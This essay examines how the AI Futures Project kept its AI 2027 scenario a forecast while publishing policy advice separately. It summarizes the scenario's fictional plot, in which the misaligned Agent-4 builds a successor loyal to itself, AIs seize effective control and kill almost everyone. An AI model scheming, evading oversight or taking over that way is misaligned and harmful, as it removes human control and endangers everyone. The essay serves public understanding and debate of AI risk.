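# Forecast or recommendation? How the AI Futures Project separated AI 2027 from its policy advice

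## What did AI 2027 say it was, and why did its authors leave out their advice?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story of how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every kind of intellectual work by the end of 2027, and what might happen in the years after. It was the first major release from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, and went online on 3 April 2025. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Four others share the byline. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, then finishing a degree at Harvard, worked on the chip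 and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them fun to read.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI systems to speed up AI research itself. China steals one of them, and the two countries then race a few months apart. By September 2027 a system called Agent-4 outdoes any human researcher, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the reader picks one of two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, AIs gain effective control of both countries, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological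 weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and works up from them to a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) that obeys people. This ending is still uncomfortable because a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the superintelligence.

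The authors insisted that nothing in *AI 2027* was advice. They published their advice elsewhere, mainly in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a story about what they think governments should do.

### One story, two uses

A forecast, or prediction, is a statement of what the author thinks will happen, or how likely an event is. A recommendation is what the author thinks someone should do. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible course of events, and it can serve as a forecast, a recommendation, or neither.

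The same words can be a forecast or advice, and a listener can't always tell which from the wording, so the speaker has to say. Suppose someone says that Anna will stay up until two revising, sleep for four hours and scrape a pass. Her flatmate, who has watched her do this before every exam, means it as a forecast. Her tutor, who thinks a last night of revision is her best chance, could mean it as advice. If Anna goes to bed at ten, the forecast was wrong, but the advice may still have been right. If she stays up and fails an exam she would have passed after a night's sleep, the advice was bad, even though the forecast was right about most of the evening.

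### Where the disclaimers sit

AI 2027 says several times that it is a forecast, not a recommendation. On the website, the first disclaimer comes in the introduction, before the story starts. After mentioning the two endings, the AI Futures Project adds that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and continues, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Footnote 4, attached to that last sentence, observes that people sometimes "mix prediction and recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling-prophecy effect". Kokotajlo and his co-authors write, "We emphatically are not doing this", and say they hope that what they depict "does not come to pass".

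The next one appears directly above the choice of endings, in a box with the heading "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". The authors write that "we do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", but they say they think the decision to slow down is better than the decision to race. They promise policy recommendations in later work, which they say will look quite different from either branch, and link to an op-ed as a preview.

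AI 2027 has a last box after the final scene of the slowdown ending, with the words "Reminder that this scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation". In it, the authors repeat that they do not endorse many actions in either ending. They add that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what its developers intend. They write that the ending "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for."

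But the PDF has its own preface, which describes how Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story but contains neither the "not a recommendation" sentence nor the footnote. They also moved the closing reminder to Appendix W, at the back, so a reader could easily finish the story without seeing it.

Because the authors wrote "many" rather than "any", they may endorse some choices besides the slowdown vote, but they do not say which. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, an emergency economic law, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do.) A reader of the scenario alone cannot tell whether the authors would want that.

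### The reasons the authors give

The first reason to leave out advice is that a forecast can be checked. The authors complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and say that by "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" and getting others to disagree in public, they make it possible to find out years later who was right. In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes their mind on an important forecast, $2,500 for a good rival scenario, and bets to people who disagree. These offers make most sense for a document about what will happen, because a dispute over what governments ought to do has no date by which it will be settled.

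The second reason, given in footnote 4, is that the authors do not want the story to come true and do not want to bring it about by predicting it. This is obvious for the race ending, but they also had grounds to disown the slowdown ending, even though it includes cured diseases and an end to poverty. Alexander, summarising the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says that even if alignment succeeds, power by default ends up with a few dozen or so tech oligarchs and White House officials, an arrangement one could fairly call "technofeudalism".

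The third reason appears only in the closing box of the slowdown ending, and concerns other people's plans. The authors want criticism from people more optimistic than themselves, and they think that many, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI", seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. They ask the companies to clarify their aims, for example in a ten-page scenario of their own. The authors could hardly make this request if the slowdown ending were their own proposal, because they are offering it as a guess at what those companies have in mind. In a footnote, they add that, judging from private conversations with people at the leading AI companies, they suspect most of them are really aiming for something closer to the race ending, in the belief that the AIs will not be misaligned in the first place and that nobody will need to slow down.

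In an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a further motive for telling a story. He said that few people had tried to think the arrival of superhuman AI all the way through, and that a scenario reaches a wide audience because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. This doesn't explain why the authors left out advice, but it shows that they wanted the forecast to affect readers as well as to be accurate.

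### The reasons a reader has to infer

A forecast can show people in power choosing badly, and *AI 2027* does so repeatedly. In the race ending, the Chinese leader, frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and he nods. Leaders also choose badly in the slowdown ending. Diplomats discuss a treaty, and engineers on both sides have workable ideas for verifying one, but the two governments do nothing. Two months later the President's AI adviser sets out three strategies, including a deal with China, and the President picks the one that amounts to "We win, they lose". A recommended plan could include such decisions only as setbacks it would have to withstand. The authors never list this among their reasons for leaving out advice, but it follows from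 the goal of predictive accuracy if they expect governments and companies to make mistakes.

It also seems likely that they did not yet have a full plan to recommend. They had opinions, and giving advice was part of the organisation's work from the start. Its *About Us* page describes Kokotajlo as overseeing the project's research "and policy recommendations". But Lifland recalls that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, and could not produce anything that seemed realistic, because they found it very hard to imagine the governments involved allowing the long delay that a safer path would need. On this reading, they left the advice out partly because an ending based on advice they believed in would have broken their rule that each step of the story be plausible.

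A third, weaker inference is that the authors left out their advice so that readers, including those who hate the idea of a treaty with China, could dispute the dates without first arguing about policy. The offers of bets and bounties fit this, though the authors never gave it as a reason.

### Writing forward, and the price of detail

The authors first wrote the period from the present to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, continuing until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. According to Lifland, the earliest version dates from the beginning of 2024, more than a year before publication. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the governments and companies involved, and on comments from over 100 people. They write that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending", and this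 process led them to the race ending.

The exercises begin in April 2027 of the story. The team explains on its *About Us* page that this is the last moment that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, because major governments will start to consider extreme moves after it. Most games have ended with superintelligence, sometimes obedient and sometimes not, and a few have escalated to a world war. In the story, the committee votes six months after the exercises' starting point.

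According to Lifland, the story is a forecast in the sense that the team wanted it to be "as plausible as possible" for the amount of detail it contains. Plausibility and detail conflict, because making a statement more specific gives people more to argue with but makes it less likely to be true. The authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions (the timing, whether the AIs are misaligned, how far governments get involved), then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, Lifland puts the chance of the specific goals they gave the misaligned AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%, and thinks any other specific guess would also have been unlikely.

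Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved this. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month of something really strange happening. The best guess for any one month is that nothing strange happens, so a writer who always follows the best guess produces a story with no surprises. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of no strange event is about 37% (0.97^33), if the months are independent. The uneventful story is therefore more likely wrong than right, even though it follows the best guess for every month. Lifland suspects the team erred in this direction and should have included more strange events, even though critics could easily have attacked them.

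The date was also a compromise. Alexander writes that by publication, Kokotajlo's median year for the rapid takeoff had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had even later medians. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The story is still a forecast, but the year in its title was not the team's central estimate.

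### Is the slowdown ending a forecast too?

The authors wrote the second ending, the slowdown, by a different method. They say they wanted to depict "a more hopeful way things could end", and they acknowledge in footnote 6 that this was harder because they were steering the story towards "a good outcome" from a difficult starting position. It took several attempts. For the race ending they had asked what would happen next, whereas for the slowdown they asked what would most likely have happened if humans were to stay in control, which is a conditional forecast. Lifland describes it that way: "if we condition on success, what does that look like?"

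A conditional forecast is a real forecast, but making one doesn't imply that the condition will be met, and he did not dispute his interviewer's recollection that the team thought the race ending more likely. Such a forecast is also a poor guide to action, because the most likely path to success can differ from the action most likely to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that governments order a pause of a few months, which leads to success one time in five, and a 2% chance that they agree to a long treaty, which leads to success four times in five. The probability of success through the pause is then 6%, and through the treaty 1.6%, so the pause accounts for nearly four-fifths of the successes. A forecaster who has to describe success should therefore describe the pause, the path with the highest P(path | success). An adviser should argue for the treaty,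 the action with the highest P(success | action).

This fits the authors' account of the slowdown ending as a best guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with the help of luck, and it explains the optimistic assumptions they disown in the closing box. A story selected for ending well is likely to include luck. For example, if people keep control after a pause of only a few months, alignment probably turned out to be fairly easy. A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long worried about losing control of AI, objected in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the race ending is "the only realistic path presented" and that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. He accepts that humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should, and says all the authors would at least grant that the people in it could not be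 confident of success.

The label "forecast" covers two different things. The race ending is the authors' guess at what will happen, while the slowdown ending is their guess at how things would go if a slowdown happened instead. Lifland says they included the slowdown ending because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and because they thought showing both would appeal to a wider range of readers. It is fair to say the slowdown ending is "not a recommendation", but calling it a forecast without mentioning that it is conditional somewhat overstates the claim.

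### What the authors could check

The team had said that a forecast can be checked against events, and in February 2026 it checked its own. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first months with what had happened. They scored each quantitative prediction by how fast progress had been relative to the story, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the story's pace overall, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

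The predictions varied in accuracy. AI 2027 had AI systems scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than OpenBrain, the leading company in the story. Computing power grew mostly on schedule. The story also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the real lead between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months.

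They then used the score to correct the forecast. In the story, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 32. At 65% of that speed, it would start after roughly 32 months and end after 49, which puts it between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to account for slower expected growth in computing power and research staff.

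The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on choices they made. Across individual predictions instead of categories, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They set those figures aside because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than the other areas. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Some of the prose is also hard to grade. One reader commented under the post that the story has companies updating their models "frequently" without saying how often. Still, the authors disclosed all of these choices, so a sceptic can redo the calculations.

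Everything they graded concerns 2025, nearly two years before the committee meets. If events get that far, the race ending can be checked too, but the slowdown ending can be checked only if somebody slows down.

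## Where did the recommendations appear, and how separate were they?

The AI 2027 team wanted a slowdown, but not the one in their published slowdown ending. In 2025 a reader asked for a second hopeful ending, built from actions the team would recommend, and one author replied that they had tried to write something much closer to that. In the abandoned version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding evidence of serious misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause work on smarter-than-human AI and enforce it by controlling computing power. (Enforcement is similar in the published slowdown ending, but AIs rather than humans drive the treaty.) Researchers then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve alignment, and a large fraction of humanity gets some vote on the resulting AI's goals.

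The team could not make this feel realistic. The same author planned to work next on the governance measures such an ending would need, and expected to publish them in papers and blog posts instead of another scenario. The reader answered that big changes of attitude always sound unrealistic beforehand. People would have laughed at anyone who predicted that the next Soviet leader would let the republics leave. If that is right, a story that has to feel plausible will tend to leave out the kind of policy the authors favoured.

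### The first advice

The recommendations first appeared in blog posts. The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, published in 2025 after the scenario, describes a world that could cope with the arrival of AGI. In that world, companies tell the government how much AI is speeding up their research. They also publish detailed arguments that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, and hold systems back when the arguments are too weak. Neither a chief executive nor the President can secretly use AI to seize power, because others log and monitor every request they make. The US and China coordinate so that neither has to rush, and they slow down if safety requires it. Inspectors and checks built into the chips mean that neither country has to trust the other.

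This describes a goal more than a set of laws. The team promised that its next project would include detailed recommendations for governments and companies. The team gave individual readers more specific suggestions about jobs, courses and donations, and asked them not to do anything extreme.

The advice had its own document, but the team's argument for it starts from the forecast's race ending and asks how people can avoid it, which is an ordinary use for a forecast. The team also says it depicted AGI in 2027 because that was plausible and because "society isn't acting with anywhere near the appropriate urgency". The second reason is harder to reconcile with the stated goal of predictive accuracy, since it is a reason to want readers alarmed and has no bearing on whether the date is right. Still, in the same post the team disclosed its later medians, which ran from 2028 to 2032.

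### One treaty, forecast and recommended

The forecast in AI 2027 is the opposite of the advice on a treaty between the US and China. In August 2027 of the story, China, which is behind in computing power, approaches American diplomats about arms control. The approaches "lead nowhere", and Washington would rather extend its lead. In the slowdown ending, the two governments talk again in December 2027 without result, and the President later settles on "We win, they lose". The AI Futures Project advises the two countries to coordinate under verification.

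The forecast and the advice are consistent. A verified treaty in 2027 would prove the forecast wrong, but whether the advice was right would depend on whether the treaty held and how well researchers used the extra time.

The forecast also identified a problem that the advice had to solve. In the story, American diplomats wonder how anyone could monitor and enforce such an agreement, and the chips and inspectors in the blog post address that question.

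### Why the advice became a scenario

By October 2025 the AI Futures Project had decided to write its advice as a scenario after all. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* called AI 2027 "a descriptive forecast" and the team's next project "prescriptive". The new story would show roughly how the US government should act as AI takes off, and a "policy playbook" would argue for the recommendations. The story was also meant to test them, through what the team calls scenario scrutiny. The team thinks many AI policies sound good in the abstract but fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better.

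The proposer writes the story by repeatedly asking what happens next. They also check whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its own interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the proposer has to explain why. Critics then change the assumptions. For example, they ask what would happen if alignment were harder than expected, if the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI took longer to arrive and China had time to build its own chip industry.

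If the proposer can't write a plausible story in which the policy solves the hard problems, the team considers that a big red flag. A proposal that comes with such a story has only met a minimum standard. The team compares this requirement to asking a construction firm for a blueprint and a cost estimate. The client can reasonably demand both, but doesn't have to award the contract to a firm that provides them.

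The post gives examples of what the test might catch. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to describe it, that they have no specific arrangement in mind. Someone who recommends retraining has to explain where displaced office workers will go once automated researchers have solved robotics too. People who want to beat China to AGI have to decide what America would do with a one-year lead, a question the team borrows from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Anyone proposing a treaty has to remember that both signatories would otherwise be racing and will probably look for ways out.

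Another example uses AI 2027 itself. In the scenario, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The team asks how much difference it would make at that moment if the law held AI companies liable for harm, and thinks it would make very little. This uses the team's forecast to test other people's recommendations, so the verdict is only as reliable as the forecast. The team accepts this. A supporter of liability who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can reject the scenario and offer another, and a policy intended as one part of a package doesn't have to solve the whole problem.

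The team's own plan also had a problem. In the draft, the US and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could replace the best human programmers. But each country would need to know that the other was not secretly training new models, and much of the technology for checking this did not exist. The writers added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The technology was missing in the real world too, so if governments may want a verified pause in a few years, somebody has to start building the devices now. The team says that writing out the plan changed its current policy priorities.

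Kokotajlo later denied that the plan strictly requires this technology. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview, he said that inspectors could visit every data centre today and confirm that the chips were cold and switched off. But this would also shut down the services customers are paying for. The new devices would make a pause much less disruptive.

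The team concedes that scenarios have drawbacks. A scenario follows a single path and can't easily show which steps the author is sure of, since a line like "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward in a story. Critics may get stuck on details that don't matter to the argument. A busy official can scan a list of principles faster than a scenario. Writing concretely may also make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped.

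The team thinks the biggest risk may be becoming attached to one scenario, because people tend to rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. It therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures. One reader objected to the equilibrium question, arguing that leaders such as President Trump often act on ego or whim. Whims are hard to write into a plan, although the team had allowed for actors who don't follow their interests, provided the writer states the reason.

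### An interim list

In December 2025, *Early US policy priorities for AGI* set out what the US government could do in the next two or three years. Nick Marsh, who had worked closely with the team, wrote it as a guest post. It was not the organisation's official view, though most of its staff tentatively agreed with it.

Marsh's two priorities were for the government to understand AGI much better and to prepare to coordinate with rivals. Marsh proposed a joint select committee of Congress that could summon the heads of AI companies for the first priority. For the second, Marsh proposed a register of AI chips and a ready-made package for converting data centres to run approved models but not train new ones. The conversion package addresses the problem in the draft scenario, and the government could start funding it without waiting for a treaty.

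Marsh also explained four labels that the team had been using internally:

- **Plan A** is an international agreement to slow down.
- **Plan B** has the US government build a lead of at least a year without such an agreement, then spend the lead on alignment.
- **Plan C**, also called "slowdown", leaves matters largely to companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment and want to buy time for it.
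- **Plan D**, also called "race", has companies racing each other, with an unconcerned one in front.

Plans C and D have alternative names that match those of AI 2027's two endings, although the government does more in the slowdown ending than it would in Plan C. Marsh thought Plan A was much the best of the four but the least likely, and that C or D was the most likely. A team with these views would naturally write about something like C and D when forecasting, and about A when giving advice.

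### What Plan A stipulates and what it predicts

The team published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. Its six authors are Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had all worked on AI 2027, along with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander rewrote some sections but is not listed as an author. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he wrote less this time and wanted more freedom to discuss the plan.

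The AI Futures Project announced Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one it considered plausible enough to aim for. The scenario's front page, as quoted in a guide to the plan by the Japanese site Timewell, calls it "primarily a recommendation". This is more accurate, because much of the story is a forecast of what would happen if governments took the advice.

In the story, the US and China begin a verified slowdown in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They prohibit rapid takeoffs driven by automated research, make AI research public, and let other companies and countries catch up. They also make sure they can destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs that match top human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment.

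Alexander describes America as "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". The President's offer of a deal is therefore assumed, but China needs a believable reason to accept it. The reason given is that China shares many of the American worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

They also assume China will cheat as much as it can. They estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and suppose China secretly trains a military AI on the other 1.5%. They calculate that this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. The plan has to achieve its aims before then, so a forecast about cheating limits how slow the recommended slowdown can be.

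Kokotajlo draws the line between recommendation and forecast somewhat differently from Alexander, in whose account America makes only good choices. Asked which parts were which, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "everything's a prediction except for the key recommendations", and pointed readers to a supplement, "Plan A assumptions", for a list. In his account, America follows the main recommendations and otherwise does what the authors would expect.

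The citizens' dividend, a payment that supports people after AIs take their jobs, shows the difference. In the story, the US pays foreigners less than its own citizens. Kokotajlo would want foreigners to receive the same amount in the long run, but the team wrote unequal payments because they thought a real government would probably choose them. A reader who had only Alexander's explanation would mistake the unequal payments for advice. Kokotajlo said he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion. He said the team had noticed it before publication and could have been clearer.

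Feasibility also affected the recommendations. Kokotajlo says the team looked for measures that politicians might conceivably adopt, then chose those it thought best, not those most likely to be adopted. The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. On those numbers, the chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe is only about 4–17%. The plan would be a poor prediction, but it may still be good advice if the alternatives are worse, as Kokotajlo believes.

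Stipulating America's choices probably also helped with a problem the team had failed to solve earlier. It had struggled to imagine governments allowing a long delay, and now it could assume that one of them wanted to. But this means scenario scrutiny can't test the most doubtful step, which is whether any President would choose the plan. It can only test whether the plan would work if one did. One reader objected that a government this worried about AI might just take over the companies, a possibility the story leaves out. The team would have had to weigh that possibility in a forecast, but in a recommendation it can choose a different policy for America.

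Within weeks of Plan A, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and then expand it internationally. Its tentative options included a temporary pause and a rule that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers. Kokotajlo now wishes that the story in Plan A had shown domestic regulation coming first, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy.

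### A forecast that assumes nobody slows down

The same people continued to publish forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the update was late partly because they had been finishing Plan A and the post on domestic regulation.

The next update, on 10 November, was more dramatic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, the same year as in the original story. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The biggest single piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

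The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the next paragraph the authors say it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. They write that ideally the whole industry would pause and an international agreement would follow, and they link to Plan A.

The assumption separates the forecast from the advice. The overall probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 is:

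P(SAR) = P(SAR | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(SAR | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

The November forecast concerns only P(SAR | no slowdown). Suppose this is 60%, and the chance of a SAR despite a slowdown is 10%. If a slowdown has a 10% chance of happening, the overall probability of a SAR is 55%. If the advice catches on and the chance of a slowdown rises to 50%, the overall probability falls to 35%, even though the forecast itself has not changed. If no SAR appears in 2027, that will count against the forecast only if no government or company has slowed down. Otherwise, the forecast will not have been tested.

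The exception is broader than Plan A, since a pause by American companies alone could also qualify. A pause would also have to come sooner than the deal in Plan A, which starts in 2029. A government that followed the story's timeline would probably act after the Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived. An industry-wide pause, which the authors now want first, could begin before the two countries had agreed on a treaty.

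## Can a scenario avoid advocating?

Some critics think anyone who publishes a detailed story about humans losing control of AI is giving advice, even if they deny it in a box at the end. Any such advice would have reached many people, since the AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the AI 2027 website within a few weeks.

The objection combines three claims. The first is that the authors meant to recommend something. The second is that readers who share a few ordinary values, such as not wanting everyone to die, can work out a policy from the story. The third is that publishing the story changes what people do. Each can be true without the others. For example, a doctor who tells a smoker to expect a heart attack within ten years may mean only to inform. The smoker can still infer that they should stop, but may smoke more out of despair.

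There is little evidence of hidden intent. In a comment under one of its blog posts, the AI Futures Project put being correct first, explaining its ideas to a wide audience second, and targeting powerful groups "maybe third". One of the harshest critics called the story an investor pitch for OpenAI but thought the authors meant well. The critic suggested that Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI had made the company's assumptions feel natural to him. A longtime acquaintance replied that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before he joined, and that most of the authors had never worked at such a company. The authors clearly take a side only on the committee's vote, where they openly say that slowing down is better than racing.

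### From story to policy

The claim about implication is harder to dismiss. Put as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A scenario has to follow one path, or a few, out of a huge number.
2. By choosing the path, the authors show readers which actors and decisions matter.
3. Readers take the options in the story to be the options that exist.
4. Most readers want humanity to survive, so they favour whichever of those options leads there.
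5. The story therefore recommends that option, whatever the authors say about it.

A scenario has to leave things out, and the AI Futures Project says it chose what to include by likelihood, which is different from choosing what is good. A reader, Yitzi, wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the takeoff into the next decade. The AI Futures Project answered that each shock is too unlikely to include, even though at least one will probably happen. Lifland later gave the same answer about strange events. But all three of Yitzi's shocks slow AI down, so leaving them out makes the story faster as well as simpler. In a faster story, emergency measures look necessary, while slow ones, such as building new institutions, look useless.

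The critic who read the scenario as an investor pitch also complained that OpenBrain's American rivals are almost absent, and that the only competitor covered at length is a Chinese company repeatedly described as inferior. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American AI is aligned in one, so a reader could easily conclude that AI safety and an American victory are the same thing. The critic also noted that the scenario omits policies such as banning military contracts for AI companies or moving development into an international consortium. In the slowdown ending, the government instead gives the leading company its competitors' computing power.

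A defender of the scenario replied that it matters far less who builds superintelligence than whether it is aligned. If every American company disappeared, the Chinese one would still build its own version of Agent-4. The plot supports this, because in the race ending the American AI is also misaligned and people die. The AI Futures Project explains the missing rivals by saying that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a fast takeoff a lead of a few months becomes a big gap in capabilities.

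That is a forecasting reason, not a political one. It can also be wrong, and by the team's own later grading, the real lead was shorter than the story's. If several companies are nearly tied, one committee's vote decides much less than it does in AI 2027, and rules that bind every company matter more. So a mistake about who is ahead can mislead readers about policy, even when the authors had no policy in mind.

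The objection is strongest on the premise about options. In *LessDoom*, a response written the day after publication, Sergey broadly accepted the timelines but thought the two endings gave readers two choices, either do what the authors think is right and get abundance or do what they think is wrong and die. Sergey predicted that "most people are going to ignore the disclaimers" and treat the scenario as a serious policy endorsement. Sergey also wanted a third ending, in which America slows down alone and Chinese labs win.

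AI 2027 acknowledges the risk that slowing down could let China win. Before the vote, OpenBrain's less worried researchers and executives warn the committee that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. But neither ending shows China winning. More cooperative options don't get an ending either. In October 2027 of the story, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. Readers can't choose that pause because there are only two buttons, one for each ending.

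A commenter under Sergey's post doubted that a third ending would show China winning after a slowdown, as Sergey expected. The commenter argued that racing encourages the other side to race, and that slowing down gives it room to slow down too. The commenter added that China may not want a race at all, and that if nobody can align the AI, it kills everyone whichever country built it. These are good reasons to doubt that a Chinese victory is likely, but they don't help a reader who has only the two endings to go on.

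### An assumption that carries a policy

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, finds an implied policy in the scenario's assumptions about technology. *My response to AI 2027* argues that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. This fits badly with the scenario's own graphics, which show cancer and ageing cured by 2029. A year later, a dozen engineered diseases kill almost everyone, as if there had been no progress in stopping infections.

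He thinks defences could be much better. By his rough figures, cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. This would not guarantee survival, but an AI might not attack if it expected the attack to partly fail. He admits that the defences work only if the AI doesn't already control local security forces, can't hack everything at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

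If defence is hopeless, the only option left is to make sure the leading AI is benevolent, and joining a well-meaning company to help it win starts to look reasonable. But if defence can work, a single dominant AI is itself a danger. Buterin would then spread AI capabilities more widely, be less hostile to open models, and put more effort into making the world hard to attack. Under either assumption, he favours alignment research, transparency and slowing down, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

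This shows that a forecast containing no "should" can still favour some policies over others. But the same is true of any forecast worth reading, just as a prediction of heavy rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. The remedy is to dispute the assumption in public, as Buterin did and as the authors had asked people to do.

Readers also drew very different policies from AI 2027. Sergey concluded that America should not slow down alone, Buterin that the world should avoid a dominant AI, and the scenario's own authors that the two countries should sign a treaty. All of them want people to survive, and they disagreed mostly because of their other beliefs about China, defence and how hard alignment is. The story therefore does not lead to one particular recommendation, although it does steer readers towards arguing about one company, one rival country and one vote.

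### When a forecast changes the outcome

A text can also change events without recommending anything. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his imaginary example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton observed that predictions about people, unlike predictions about the orbit of Halley's comet, become part of the situation people respond to. In another example, close to the subject of AI 2027, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "defensive" moves with its own, and the growing stockpiles help to cause the war.

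People often forget that Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prophecy to begin as a false belief, which then causes the behaviour that makes it true. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been correct from the start. In a footnote he names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. Most people now call this a self-defeating prophecy.

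A small example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Country B loses 4 units if it starts a crash AI programme, and 10 if country A races while B is unprepared. If p is the chance that A races, B should start its programme when 10p > 4, or when p is above 40%. B's officials initially put p at 30%, so they do nothing. A would race only in response to B, so it does nothing either. Then a respected team publishes a forecast that puts p at 70%. B's officials average the two figures and move to 50%, which is high enough for B to start its programme. A races in response, so the forecast has caused the race it predicted.

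Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that both countries are already about to race. Each would lose 4 units by racing, plus another 100 if the race ended with AIs taking over, which they think has a 5% chance. The expected loss from racing is 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 9. Under a verified deal, each country would lose 10 to delays and inspections, so neither wants one. Then a forecast leads them to raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover to 20%. The expected loss from racing rises to 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 24, so both countries sign the deal, and the race in the forecast never takes place.

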